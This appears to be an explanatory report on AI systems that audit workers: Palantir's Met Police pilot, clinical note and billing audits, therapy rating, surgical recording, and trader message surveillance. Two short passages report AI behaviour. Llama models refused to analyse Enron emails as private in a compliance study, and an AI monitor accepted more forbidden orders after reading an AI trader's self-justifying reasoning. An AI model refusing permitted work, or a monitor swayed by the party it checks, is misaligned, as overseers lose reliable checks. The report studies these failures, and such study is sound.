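Deller was dismissed about six months after the April operation, even with an accelerated hearing, so many of the other cases may still be open. The Met does not appear to have published how many of the officers it assessed or investigated have since been cleared, disciplined or dismissed. In its April announcement, the force did report that it had dismissed an officer with four written warnings and was considering another 84 cases, but all of these came under new vetting regulations, and it did not attribute them to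 Palantir's software.

The April results also leave untested the most disputed part of the system, inferring misconduct from sickness or heavy overtime, because none of the published categories depends on it. Rostering, attendance and undeclared memberships are governed by clear rules, and records can go a long way towards showing whether an officer broke them. The results therefore support combining records to enforce such rules, but they don't show that the software can identify a corrupt officer from a pattern of absences.

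### The Federation's response

The Metropolitan Police Federation, the staff association for more than 30,000 of the force's officers, responded within days. In its *MPF Statement on Use of AI to monitor Police Officers*, general secretary Matt Cane called the use of AI "an outrageous and unforgivable invasion of privacy". He said the Federation had known for several weeks that the Met would upgrade its device-monitoring software, but not that the upgrade would include Palantir's AI.

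The Met had already publicly confirmed the pilot in February, when the Police Federation criticised it as "automated suspicion" and warned that the software could mistake illness or an unsustainable workload for wrongdoing. The data protection assessment supports the complaint that nobody consulted the officers. In it, the project team answered "Considered and not required" to a question about whether it planned to consult the people whose data it would use.

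On March 31, more than three months after the data transfers began, the force's own data protection officer recommended explaining the project to all staff and advised that the Met would have to tell employees it was using their records for a new purpose. Colbert and Osborne-Crowley's sources said they eventually received a "very harshly written" message on the force's intranet. PCS, the union for civilian staff, said the Met had informally told it of plans to monitor its members too, but had not formally consulted it.

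Cane's most specific objection was to "continuous 24/7 geo-location tracking", which he said could follow officers on rest days and at home. He feared that managers would use location data to challenge overtime claims or sickness absence without establishing the facts. It is unclear how much location tracking the Met did. Its April announcement did not mention location data, and the force could have checked office attendance from building passes or computer log-ins. The assessment lists tracking among the project's activities, which gives his fear some basis but doesn't show that anyone analysed where officers went off duty.

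The Federation advised its members to be "extremely cautious" about carrying work devices when off duty. That advice is hard to follow because, as one officer told Colbert and Osborne-Crowley, the force can discipline people for not logging in enough. Another officer planned to keep any new work laptop in the garage, inside a bag that blocks its signals.

The Federation also said it was taking legal advice and would consider action under Article 8 of the Human Rights Act, which protects private life. It does not appear to have brought a case.

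The Met replied that it was only bringing together data it already lawfully held, and that earlier warnings would let it treat officers more fairly and consistently. Jukes told a London Assembly committee in May that officers were not under any "additional surveillance in the workplace". That is defensible if surveillance means collecting new records, but an officer is more exposed when investigators can search her sickness, complaints and phone activity together than when they are held in separate databases. In June Jukes himself described the system as an "always on 'discovery' tool" that could identify wrongdoing at any hour, which is close to what the Federation was complaining about.

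### The blocked £50 million contract

While the pilot was running, the Met negotiated a much larger deal with Palantir, worth about £25 million a year for two years. It was mainly meant to automate intelligence analysis in criminal investigations, along with office work such as compiling reports. Jukes projected savings of £75.5 million, or about £25 million after the cost of the contract. The tool for monitoring officers would have become part of this system.

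The Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime must approve any Met spending above £500,000. The pilot did not need approval because the Met paid £489,999 for the original work. On May 21, 2026, the deputy mayor, Kaya Comer-Schwartz, refused to approve the larger contract. According to the London Assembly's *Questions over “clear and serious breach” of procurement rules* (2026), her main reason was that the Met had seriously considered only one supplier. The mayor's office also questioned the contract's value for money.

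Jukes disputed the charge. He wrote that the Met had compared the suppliers on an approved government list and found only one that could do the work. He argued that the dispute was about the mayor's office's own approval procedure and that nobody had broken the law. He added that a representative of the mayor's office did not object at the March 31 meeting that endorsed the Met's approach. But according to his own timeline, on April 10 the representative raised concerns about the pace, well before the refusal.

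In April, a spokesperson for the mayor, Sadiq Khan, complicated the dispute by raising concerns about giving public money to firms that "act contrary to London's values". Many campaigners opposed Palantir because of its work for the Israeli military and American immigration enforcement. Palantir sued the mayor's policing office, claiming that it had made a "politicised decision" in breach of procurement law. By September, Khan faced a search of his texts and emails in the case, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Sadiq Khan’s texts and emails to be searched* (2026).

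The two sides reached a settlement on October 14. *Sadiq Khan backs down from comments about Palantir’s ‘values’* (Prinsley, 2026) reports that the policing office said Palantir's values and ethics had played no part in its decision, and acknowledged that the spokesperson's remark could have given the wrong impression. The settlement may have cost the public up to £3.3 million. It did not revive the contract, but Palantir is free to bid for the work again.

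The mayor's office objected to how the Met had chosen and priced a supplier, so the refusal was not a victory for the officers. Jukes noted that Comer-Schwartz's letter did not mention data protection. If the Met had held an open competition and bought the same tool from another company, it would have resolved the procurement objection without addressing the Federation's complaints.

The refusal left the monitoring tool without the contract that was meant to cover it. The Met had already extended the pilot several times, most recently to May 15, and in June it asked the mayor's office to let it keep the capability for another 12 months. *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns* (Jaffer, 2026) reports that Palantir's British chief executive, Louis Mosley, told the London Assembly's police committee on December 2, 2026, that the Met was running a pilot with the company on "integrity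 problems within the Met". At the same meeting, Anna Cardoso of the civil-liberties group Liberty said that freedom of information requests were not revealing enough about how the police use AI.

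## How AI reviews clinical notes and consultations

In medicine, the people under audit usually write the record themselves. A doctor decides what goes into her notes, and her hospital, the patient's insurer and the government may all later judge her work from them. Supervisors of psychotherapists more often use a recording of the session. These auditors look for different things:

| Auditor | Record | Standard | Result | Who acts on it |
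|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital quality department | Notes, test results, drug and fluid records | A published measure of good care, or colleagues' grades | Pass or fail, or a grade | Quality staff and the physician |
| Private insurer | The bill, and sometimes the notes | Billing rules for each level of visit | Payment at the billed level or a lower one | The insurer, then the doctor if she appeals |
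| US Medicare agency | Charts of patients in private Medicare plans | Whether the chart supports each diagnosis the plan reported | A list of unsupported diagnoses | Medical coders, then the plan, which may have to repay money |
| Therapy supervisor | Audio of the session | A rating scale for that type of therapy | Scores for skills such as empathy | The supervisor and the therapist |

### Checking a chart against a rule

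At the San Diego hospitals, a language model checks sepsis care against a written federal measure. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the measure requires treatments such as antibiotics and fluid within set times. The measure has 63 steps, and one omission fails the whole case. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), the software prompts the model with 17 questions from the measure's protocol. In a three-month study, the researchers logged 3,766 of these queries.

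Boussina and colleagues tested a version that used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model Meta released in 2024. They ran the model three times and took the majority answer, which removes occasional errors but not a misreading that the model repeats every time.

A hypothetical patient weighs 80 kilograms and has dangerously low blood pressure. The measure sets a target of 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram, or 2,400 millilitres for this patient. The software must first establish when the sepsis began, because the deadlines run from that moment. It then compares the target with the fluid recorded in the chart, which is 1,500 millilitres. Since that is too little, the model searches the physician's notes for an accepted reason. It finds that she limited the fluid because of the patient's heart failure, so this part of the case passes.

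Without that sentence the case would fail, even if the physician had the same reason in mind and gave exactly the same treatment.

### Better care or better notes?

The main weakness of auditing from notes is that a note records what the clinician wrote, which may differ from what she did. A thorough note can even describe an examination that never took place.

In the San Diego trial, physicians who received prompt feedback from the AI audit met the sepsis measure in 82.9% of cases, compared with 70.1% for the others. The biggest difference was in the fluid requirement, which 1.7% of cases failed in the feedback group and 13.2% in the other group. But the share of patients who received the full amount of fluid did not rise by a statistically significant amount. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that physicians may have become better at documenting exemptions without treating patients differently.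 The trial was too small to settle whether this happened, and some patients may well have received fluid they would otherwise have missed.

Auditors have rules against some kinds of misleading notes. Cigna's *Evaluation and Management Services* (2025), a billing policy of the American insurer, rejects notes whose wording is the same as, or similar to, earlier entries or another patient's chart. Software can easily detect that kind of copying, but a false statement in new wording is much harder to detect.

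### How often models agree with human reviewers

Most accuracy studies test how well a model reads a chart by comparing its answers with those of people who read the same chart. These studies can't show whether the chart itself is accurate.

In San Diego, the model and expert reviewers agreed on 92% of the 301 cases. This figure probably overstates the model's performance somewhat. The reviewers belonged to the study team and checked whether they agreed with the system's answer, which is easier than reaching a verdict independently. The team also improved the system during the trial as reviewers found problems.

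Even 92% agreement leaves room for many mistaken flags. It implies about 24 disagreements across the 301 cases, and only about 67 of those cases ultimately failed the measure. If the model had wrongly failed all 24, about a quarter of its flags would have been false positives. If it had wrongly passed all 24, it would have missed more than a third of the real failures. Boussina and colleagues do not report how many disagreements were of each kind.

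*An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026) describes a larger test at several sites, in which a language model extracted information for a clinical registry, a database where hospitals pool details of their patients' treatment and results. The researchers compared its output on 4,214 items with the consensus of two experienced human reviewers. The model matched the consensus exactly on 87% of the items and partly on 2%, got 9% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The two reviewers had agreed about 98% of the time before they settled their differences, so the model was less reliable than either of them.

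Accuracy also varied widely between questions. Overall accuracy, with some credit for partial matches, was 89.6%, but it fell to 84.0% when the researchers counted each of the 232 questions equally. The model did much better on questions about whether a patient had received a drug or experienced a particular event than on questions that required clinical interpretation.

Human reviewers are a less reliable benchmark for sepsis. Boussina and colleagues note that reviewers often disagree about the SEP-1 measure, and *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes part of the chart review as subjective. It reports average compliance of about 49% among American hospitals. Some of the variation in compliance between hospitals may therefore reflect how their reviewers read charts, and using the same model everywhere could at least make the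 readings more consistent.

The Salford project in England used a different standard, which was whether clinicians considered the text "perfect". A doctor can fall short of that without making an error. Hudson and colleagues had 1,876 discharge summaries that clinicians had graded, and they trained models to recognise "perfect" text in three sections of the summary. They set aside a tenth of the summaries, fewer than 200, for the final test.

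Detecting a missed diagnosis is harder still. The reviewer has to judge what a competent doctor would have suspected at the time, while already knowing how the case turned out. The chart is little help, because a doctor who never considered a blood clot will not have mentioned one. The registry results suggest that models are weakest on such questions, although that study did not test the detection of diagnostic errors. Software can more easily flag suspicious sequences, such as a patient going home from the emergency department and returning two days later with a stroke. Doctors can then decide whether anyone was at fault.

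### Cutting a doctor's pay before reading the note

An insurer's audit affects doctors more immediately because it can change what they earn. American doctors bill office visits by level. For a patient they already know, level 3 requires fairly simple decisions or 20 to 29 minutes of the doctor's time that day. Level 4 requires moderately complex decisions or 30 to 39 minutes, and level 5 requires highly complex decisions or at least 40 minutes.

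Suppose a patient comes in with a sore throat, and the doctor also adjusts his diabetes and blood pressure drugs. If she spends 35 minutes on him, she can bill level 4. But if the main diagnosis on the bill is "sore throat", the visit may look overpriced to anyone who hasn't read her notes.

On October 1, 2025, Cigna began lowering some level 4 and level 5 bills by one level, a practice called downcoding. *Cigna's downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups* (Cantrell, 2025) reports that Cigna gave sore throat and earache as examples of diagnoses that might not justify the higher levels. The company selected doctors whose bills over 12 months were consistently higher than their peers'. Doctors who disagreed with a reduction had to appeal and fax their records.

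*Cigna Clarifies Terms, Conditions of Its High-Level E/M Downcoding Policy* (Pierce, 2025) reported that Cigna told the Texas Medical Association it would review each claim individually. But Cigna later confirmed to Maryland's regulator that it lowered the code based on its own internal assessment and left the doctor to supply further information on appeal. Cigna does not appear to have said whether the process used AI, and a simple statistical rule could have produced the same result. Either way, the bill prompted the reduction, and the doctor lost money before anyone had read the medical record that could have supported the higher code.

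The American Medical Association (AMA), which publishes the billing codes, objected in a letter to Cigna before the policy began. The AMA (2025) pointed out that under its guidelines the final diagnosis does not by itself determine how complex a visit was. A doctor may need extensive tests to establish that an alarming symptom has a harmless cause. The AMA also complained that Cigna had not explained which details on a bill would trigger a reduction, which made it hard for doctors to appeal. Family physicians had particular reason to worry because they often deal with several chronic conditions in one visit.

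Cigna replied that more than 97% of the doctors who billed these levels would be unaffected by the policy. AHIP (2026), the insurers' trade association, defended downcoding to Maryland legislators as a targeted response to a few outliers. It cited an estimate that Medicare wrongly paid $6.7 billion for such visits in 2010, or 21% of what it spent on them. That estimate is old, and it includes visits that lacked documentation as well as those with the wrong code. It suggests that insurers have a real problem, but it doesn't show that a particular doctor with high bills is overcharging, since she may have sicker patients than her peers.

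AHIP also accused doctors of using AI to maximise their billing. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that companies that make AI billing tools blame the American billing system, not the AI, for the rising costs. If doctors' bills rise after software helps them write fuller notes, an auditor who sees only the bills cannot tell whether the notes exaggerate or the doctors previously failed to charge for work they did.

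Neither Cigna nor its critics appear to have published how often the reductions were correct. Cigna's exemption rule is the best clue to the error rate it was willing to tolerate. After five reductions, a doctor could ask Cigna to review a selection of her records, and it would exempt her if she had billed at least 80% of the reduced claims correctly. A doctor who had billed 75% of them correctly would therefore stay in the programme, even though three in four of the reductions had been wrong.

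The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. The AMA accepts that insurers may flag doctors whose billing differs greatly from their peers', but it wants insurers to request and read those doctors' records before reducing payment. This would cost insurers more per case, but they would also learn how often their flags were right.

Maryland's regulator sided with the doctors on procedural grounds. State law gives an insurer 30 days to pay a claim, refuse all or part of it with a reason, or say what further information it needs. Cigna had instead changed the code and paid the lower amount. In the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Consent Order* (2026), Cigna agreed to pay an $80,000 penalty and stop the automatic reductions in the state. The order did not decide whether any of the reduced bills had been correct. It also confirmed that an insurer can demand records from a doctor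 if an audit finds a pattern of improper coding.

Hille and Bazos (2026) reported in *Maryland orders Cigna to halt underpaying doctors or give cause* that Cigna had reprocessed all the affected Maryland claims back to October 1, 2025, but the regulator did not know how many claims were affected. Cigna said it would continue limited reviews within Maryland law.

Rules elsewhere vary by state. In April 2026, the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Bulletin 26-9* (2026) reminded all health insurers in the state that they may not downcode claims before obtaining the information to justify it. The AMA's *State Advocacy Update* (2026) reported that Indiana passed a law that bars insurers from downcoding based solely on a diagnosis or solely on an automated tool, including AI, and lets doctors appeal several reductions together. Becker's *Cigna debuts controversial downcoding policy, on hold for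 California HMO plans* reported that Cigna held the policy back from those plans while a state regulator reviewed it. These restrictions have not ended the practice nationally. Hardy's *Are payors downcoding your evaluation and management services?* warned medical practices in September 2026 that more insurers were adopting automatic downcoding.

### Medicare's larger chart audits

Insurers also face this kind of audit. In Medicare Advantage, the federal government pays private plans to cover older and disabled people, and it pays more for sicker patients, so plans gain from reporting more diagnoses. Government auditors compare the diagnoses with patients' charts and can recover money for those the charts do not support.

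In May 2025, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, announced a large expansion of these audits (CMS, 2025). It was several years behind on them, and federal estimates put the overbilling at about $17 billion a year. The agency said it would use "advanced systems" to review charts and flag unsupported diagnoses. Human coders would then check each flagged diagnosis, and the agency planned to increase their number from 40 to about 2,000 by September 2025.

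It also planned to audit all of the roughly 550 eligible plans each year, up from about 60, and to examine 35 to 200 records per plan instead of 35. That would raise the annual total from about 2,100 records to between about 19,000 and 110,000.

The announcement did not mention AI, but the law firm Manatt, in *Dr. Oz Launches New Era of Scrutiny of Medicare Advantage Overpayments*, took the reference to technology as a hint that the agency would use AI. The agency gave no accuracy figures for the software.

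Medicare's design is more cautious than Cigna's, because a human coder checks the chart before anyone loses money. This check should remove many false positives if coders have enough time, but it won't find unsupported diagnoses that the software failed to flag. Doctors also face less financial risk than under downcoding, because the plan repays the money. But a plan that loses money over sparse notes has good reason to press its doctors to write more detailed ones.

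On November 16, 2026, the agency proposed new audit rules for the programme that it estimated would recover an average of $9 billion for each year of payments, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). The public can comment on the proposal until January 19, 2027.

### Rating therapy sessions

A supervisor can learn little about how a therapist treats patients from the therapist's notes. Recordings are much better evidence, but supervisors rarely have time to listen to more than a few. Lyssn, a Seattle company, sells software that transcribes sessions and rates the therapist's skills.

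Much of the research behind AI review of therapy sessions concerns motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. Trained raters count how often the therapist asks open questions or reflects back what the client has said, and give overall scores for qualities such as empathy. The software learns to predict these ratings from the transcript. The supervisor and the therapist can then see the scores alongside the passages that produced them.

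*Rate My Therapist* (2015), by Bo Xiao, Zac Imel and colleagues, tested an early system on 200 counselling sessions. The system's empathy scores correlated at 0.65 with those of human raters, accounting for about 42% of the variation. Like TrustStat's ratings of police, such scores are better suited to comparing large groups than to judging one person. Current language models may well do better. Some of the researchers later founded the company Lyssn, so independent tests would be especially useful.

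For *It's Hard to Argue with a Computer* (2018), Tad Hirsch and colleagues asked 21 counsellors and trainees about a related system. Participants discussed the risk that employers would misuse the scores, and whether people would treat a computer's rating as more objective than it is. A therapist can argue with a supervisor who misjudged a silence but may find it harder to dispute a score, especially if the supervisor hasn't listened to the session.

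Unions of therapists and nurses in the United States have so far objected more to AI replacing their members' judgement than to AI scoring it. National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union, has campaigned against hospital software that estimates how sick patients are. The National Union of Healthcare Workers, which represents therapists at the Californian health system Kaiser Permanente, has sought protection against AI taking over their work. Most organised opposition to AI audit has come from medical associations, mainly over pay.

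### Sabotage in the operating room

Of these monitors, the OR Black Box drew the strongest reported reaction. It records what staff do and say during surgery and uses AI to analyse the recordings. Its inventor, the surgeon Teodor Grantcharov, had thought his performance in an operation was "spectacular" until he watched a video of it. He told MIT Technology Review (*This AI-powered “black box” could make surgery safer*, 2024) that his inefficiencies had turned a 30-minute operation into a 90-minute one. His team installed the first prototype in a Toronto hospital. He told Stanford Medicine (2022) that the recordings drew his attention to how surgical teams communicate and what distracts them.

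Grantcharov realised early that surgeons would accept the recorder only if they felt safe from punishment. Stanford's hospital promised to use the results to improve its systems, not to assess individuals. The recording system also blurs faces, distorts voices and deletes recordings within 30 days. Until then, administrators can still see the operating room number, according to an MIT Technology Review newsletter that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. Anyone who also has the surgical schedule could probably work out who was there.

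These protections did not satisfy everyone. Apex Anesthesia's *The OR Black Box®* describes the recorder's first American installation, in New York, where somebody unplugged cameras and staff stopped talking during operations. Some did not want to work in the room, so scheduling cases there was a daily struggle. The silence may have been more dangerous than the unplugged cameras, since surgical teams rely on speech to warn one another of problems.

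The reports of sabotage are credible because MIT Technology Review also described it, but they don't indicate its scale. Apex Anesthesia's account is second-hand and describes individual reluctance rather than an organised boycott. Its writers had been sceptical and half expected the recorder to disappear, but later saw merit in it as more hospitals adopted it and published their experience.

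## How AI reviews traders' messages and calls

Banks and brokers have monitored their staff's messages for much longer than police forces or hospitals have used AI to audit theirs, mainly because regulators require it. A brokerage that never reviewed its traders' emails would be breaking the rules, whereas a police department doesn't have to buy software that reviews its footage. The argument in finance is more about how to monitor people without overwhelming the reviewers than about whether to monitor them.

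### The duty to keep messages and review them

Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, requires American brokers to keep communications about their business for at least three years. FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokerage firms, requires them to review messages too, under *3110. Supervision*. A licensed supervisor must review internal messages as well as letters and emails to and from outsiders, and "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review". The firm must record who reviewed each message, when, and what it did about any significant problem.

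Firms must look for messages about certain subjects, such as customer complaints and instructions about money, but can decide how much of the rest to review according to the risk. A supervisor can delegate parts of the work but remains responsible for it. She generally may not report to the people she supervises or have her pay set by them, and the firm must guard against supervising someone less strictly because of the revenue he brings in.

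Rule 3110's review duty covers only written messages. In the European Union and Britain, firms must also record telephone calls that relate to trades and keep the recordings for five years. Separately, the Market Abuse Regulation, which has EU and British versions, requires firms to detect and report suspected insider dealing and market manipulation. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, traces the British duty to article 16 of the regulation and to the reporting rules of Britain's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

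For years, banks kept many incriminating messages without acting on them. In 2012, regulators found that traders at Barclays had asked colleagues in writing to submit figures that would move Libor, a benchmark interest rate used in loans and derivatives. Two years later, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined five banks £1.1 billion for failings in foreign-exchange trading. Traders at rival banks had shared information about clients in chat rooms, sometimes using code names for the clients. Many banks then restricted chat rooms that connected traders at different firms and extended their surveillance of the remaining channels.

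### From a message to a report

The bank's systems first copy emails, chats and recorded calls into an archive. Banks keep having to add communication channels. *AI surveillance tool brings prediction markets under compliance watch* (Cohen, 2026) describes a product that links employees' Slack and Telegram chats with their trades on prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

Software then transcribes the calls and translates messages where necessary. Traders use a lot of jargon and may switch languages mid-conversation, which can cause errors. *Roundtable 4 report*, an account of an industry discussion, describes languages other than English as a critical challenge that AI transcription should help with.

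The oldest way to search the text is with a word list, which flags any message containing a listed word or phrase. Compliance staff call these flags alerts. This method can work badly, as *Analysis of Communication Pattern with Scammers in Enron Corpus* (2015) shows on a small scale. The researchers ran their own list of 40 words over the inboxes of four people they had identified as fraudulent at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The messages flagged for "gift", "audit", "incentive" and "legal" were false positives, so the researchers dropped those words.

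Dropping a word from the list saves time, but the list will then miss anyone who writes openly about an illicit gift. No list will catch a code name that traders have just invented. The Enron list also flagged messages about bribery in Puerto Rico and threats against a female employee. The researchers counted these messages as less relevant because they were looking for a different fraud, but a compliance department would want to see them.

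Trained classifiers are more flexible because they weigh the whole message instead of looking for one phrase. They learn from messages that people have labelled as suspicious or innocent. Their main weakness is that they have few examples of real misconduct to learn from. If the labels come from analysts' past decisions, a classifier will also learn to ignore the kinds of messages that analysts wrongly dismissed.

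Language models can follow written instructions, read a long conversation and explain why part of it looks suspicious, but they can also refuse. *Scout* (2025) describes an attempt to use Meta's Llama models to investigate the Enron emails. The models often treated the request as unethical because they identified the messages as private. Newer models may be more willing, but a bank would still need to count refusals, because a message the model declined to analyse could otherwise look the same as one it had cleared.

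An analyst, often in a large offshore team, then opens the alert, reads the surrounding messages, and either closes it or escalates it to more senior compliance staff. *Roundtable 4 report* predicts that smaller, more technical teams will gradually replace the offshore ones as the models improve and false positives fall.

If the suspicion remains, a British firm sends the FCA a suspicious transaction and order report, which records only a suspicion. In the United States, FINRA requires firms to promptly investigate, internally, any trade that may have involved insider dealing or manipulation. Firms that do investment banking must tell FINRA about these investigations every quarter, and within five business days if they conclude that somebody broke the rules.

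### One phrase in two conversations

Suppose a bank's word list includes "keep this between us". On the same Tuesday, two employees type "keep this between us until Friday".

The first employee is a trader writing to the colleague at the next desk. They have been discussing a restaurant booking and a card for a manager who retires on Friday. The second employee advises companies on takeovers. He is replying to a trader who asked whether "the Dutch thing" was still on. Twenty minutes later, that trader buys ten times his usual number of shares in a Dutch chemicals company.

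The word list flags both messages for the same reason, so the analyst cannot tell which to open first. If the adviser had written "not a word until Friday", the list would not have flagged his message.

A language model that reads the surrounding conversation should easily interpret the exchange about the retirement party. The second conversation is harder, because without the trading records "the Dutch thing" could be a holiday. With those records, the model can connect the request for secrecy, the country and the unusually large purchase, and move the alert to the top of the analyst's queue. If the company announces a takeover on Friday and its shares jump, the case becomes much stronger. A review on Tuesday night can't include that evidence, so the bank would need to review the messages again after the announcement.

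The trader may still be innocent. He could have been filling an order a client placed that morning, and the analyst would need to check when the order arrived and whether the adviser knew about the takeover. A model with access to both messages and trades also has more chances to find coincidences, because traders buy and sell all day and some of their ordinary purchases will follow an odd remark.

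### How many alerts are false

Banks do not appear to publish how many alerts their message surveillance produces or how many their analysts close. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) cites industry estimates that more than 95% of alerts in money-laundering and trade surveillance are false positives, but the rate for messages could be quite different.

An alert is usually counted as false when an analyst closes it. But an analyst with hundreds of alerts to clear may close some real cases, which would make the system look less accurate than it was. The share of alerts closed is therefore a good measure of wasted work, but a poorer measure of how often the software is wrong.

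Much of the recent information comes from companies that sell surveillance software. *Banks boost AI surveillance but operational gaps stay* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey of senior surveillance and compliance staff that the vendor Shield commissioned from the research firm 1LoD. More than 90% of the institutions still had "alert-heavy" systems. False positives were the most common serious complaint, and 52% of firms rated them as highly significant. Only 7% gave regulatory pressure that rating. The problem of false positives had not meaningfully improved since 2024, although banks were spending more on AI.

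Shield benefits if banks are unhappy with their existing systems, so some caution about the survey is warranted. But a company that sells AI surveillance has little reason to make up a finding that AI spending hasn't achieved much so far. Shield blames the limited results on old technology and scattered data.

Shield's claims about its own product deserve more scepticism, because no independent test appears to have checked them. The company says its software produced about a third as much "alert noise" as older systems and about three times as many escalations worth acting on. If both figures applied to the same bank, analysts who used to get 100 alerts, one of them useful, would instead get 36, three of them useful. That would be a large improvement, though 33 of the 36 alerts would still be false alarms. Shield also claims "up to" 44% higher accuracy, but that figure means little unless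 we know how the company measured accuracy and what the typical gain was.

### Language models against simpler software

No independent test of language models on traders' messages appears to have been published. The FCA ran a three-month trial of AI surveillance tools in 2024, but its *Market Abuse Surveillance TechSprint* describes the data as transaction reports, order books, news and prices. Some participants built models meant to reduce false positives, but the FCA does not seem to have published the models' error rates.

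The closest recent test also used trading records. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) generated 900 artificial examples, half of which showed one of five kinds of market manipulation. In spoofing, for example, a trader places large orders and cancels them to mislead others about demand. Each language model saw one marked record with up to four records on either side, and had to decide whether the marked one was part of a scheme. The researchers compared the models with hand-written rules and with logistic regression, a simple statistical method.

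| Detector | F1 | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.2% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.9% | 59.5% | 91.7% |
| Claude Fable | 70.0% | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Hand-written rules | 70.0% | 79.7% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62.4% | 61.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.6% | 62.6% | 70.9% |

The best language models did about as well as the hand-written rules and much worse than logistic regression. The comparison is a little unfair to the language models, because logistic regression learned from 900 labelled examples and they had none. Those examples came from the same generator as the test, whereas a bank's next case of manipulation may not resemble earlier ones. In one scheme, traders push prices around at the end of a trading period. The detectors had no information about when the period ended, but logistic regression still scored 100% on this scheme, probably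 because it had learned regularities in how the generator wrote its examples.

The figures imply that Claude Fable flagged roughly a quarter of the innocent records and Kimi K3 more than half. Most of their flags were still correct because half the records in the test were guilty. At a bank, where a far smaller share of records is guilty, analysts would face more false positives than they could review.

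The language models also relied on clues that a bank might not have. In one version of the test, the account names revealed each account's role. Replacing them with neutral names lowered the models' F1 scores by 8 to 18 percentage points, even though the trades were the same.

A second experiment is more relevant to messages because it tested how reading a trader's own explanation affects a monitor. The traders were AI models, and the monitors judged whether their orders complied with the rules of a simulated market. Claude Fable accepted 8 of 128 forbidden orders when it was given the order, the rules and the state of the account. When it was also given the trader's reasoning and claims of compliance, it accepted 19. An explicit instruction to check the order reduced this to 2. The effect was not clear for the other three models.

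If human traders' explanations have a similar effect, giving a monitor the whole conversation could sometimes make it less accurate. For example, the trader who bought the Dutch shares might have mentioned a promising research note, and the monitor could treat that as an innocent reason for the purchase without checking whether the note existed.

### Trades the software never received

Even an accurate monitor cannot flag a record it never receives. The most expensive recent example is JPMorgan, the largest American bank. In 2021, while connecting to a new exchange, the bank discovered that its surveillance of several trading venues was not working properly. According to the OCC (2024), the federal agency that supervises national banks, JPMorgan had failed to monitor billions of instances of trading on at least 30 venues worldwide.

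The worst gap was on one American exchange, where JPMorgan missed billions of order messages between 2014 and 2021. These messages are electronic instructions to buy, sell or cancel, not chats between traders. Most came from three algorithmic trading firms that used the bank's access to the exchange. SteelEye's *J.P. Morgan Securities Fine*, a summary by a surveillance vendor, reports that the bank missed over 99% of the order messages on that exchange.

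The CFTC (2024), the American derivatives regulator, said when it announced its penalty that the cause was JPMorgan's failure to set up some of its data feeds correctly. Every quarter, the bank compared some of its surveillance data with other records to check that nothing was missing. But it left out data that came directly from exchanges because it assumed that this was a "golden source" that didn't need testing, even though accurate exchange data could still fail to reach the bank's surveillance system.

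In March 2024, the OCC fined JPMorgan $250 million and the Federal Reserve fined it $98.2 million for failing to monitor orders. The CFTC added $200 million in May but allowed the bank to offset half of that against the other penalties, so the total came to about $448 million. The CFTC's announcement did not allege that any of the orders the bank had failed to monitor were manipulative.

Johnson (2024) recalled in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Settlement Agreement Resolving Enforcement Action* that JPMorgan had already agreed to pay $920 million in 2020 over spoofing and manipulation, and had then pointed to improvements in its surveillance. The billions of missed orders came to light the following year. JPMorgan said it had closed the gaps by 2023, and the OCC lifted its order on March 30, 2026. PYMNTS's *OCC Clears JPMorgan Chase After Trade Surveillance Program Upgrade*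 quotes the agency as saying that the bank's safety and soundness no longer required the order.

Smaller versions of this failure seem to be fairly common. The FCA's *Market Watch 79* (2024) describes failures at three unnamed firms. One bought a system that looked for insider dealing by combining price movements with news, but nobody noticed that the news feed was switched off. The system produced no insider-dealing alerts for more than three years, and the firm found out only when the FCA asked about a suspicious trade the firm had not reported.

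The second firm's mistake was harder to notice. It built its own system to detect insider dealing in corporate bonds. The system was meant to raise an alert if the price moved sharply soon after a trade, but because of a coding error, the alert worked only if the firm also traded the bond on the day the price moved. This made little difference for frequently traded bonds, but many bonds go days without a trade. The firm was convinced the system worked because it produced a reasonable number of good alerts, some of which led to reports to the FCA. The third firm was missing the orders that some clients sent directly to one exchange, and it also wrongly believed its system worked because it was getting alerts from its other business.

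A monitor can therefore have high precision and still have a coverage failure. A firm that checks only its alerts won't learn about the ones that should have appeared. It also has to compare the records the monitor received with the records that exist, and feed in artificial cases to see whether they trigger alerts. The FCA looked at how nine investment banks tested one type of surveillance and found that about half concentrated on adjusting alert thresholds, which won't reveal a missing data feed.

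Messages can go missing in similar ways if a bank forgets to connect a new chat system or if traders move to private apps. The CFTC (2021) fined JPMorgan $75 million over traders' use of such apps. Coverage matters even more when the model links messages to trades, as in the Dutch example. If the purchase happened on a venue the bank had failed to connect, the model would receive only an ambiguous remark about "the Dutch thing".

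### What regulators expect of AI surveillance

Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic broadly accept AI in surveillance, provided that the firm remains responsible for it. FINRA's *GenAI* describes the regulator's rules as technologically neutral, so the duty to supervise under Rule 3110 is the same whether a firm uses people, a word list or a language model. Baker Donelson, an American law firm, reads FINRA's guidance as requiring firms that supervise staff with generative AI to have policies on the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy.

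Johnson wrote that relying on an outside software provider is no defence, and that even compliance programmes with advanced AI may fail. If a vendor will not explain how its model works, the bank has to answer for errors it may be unable to investigate.

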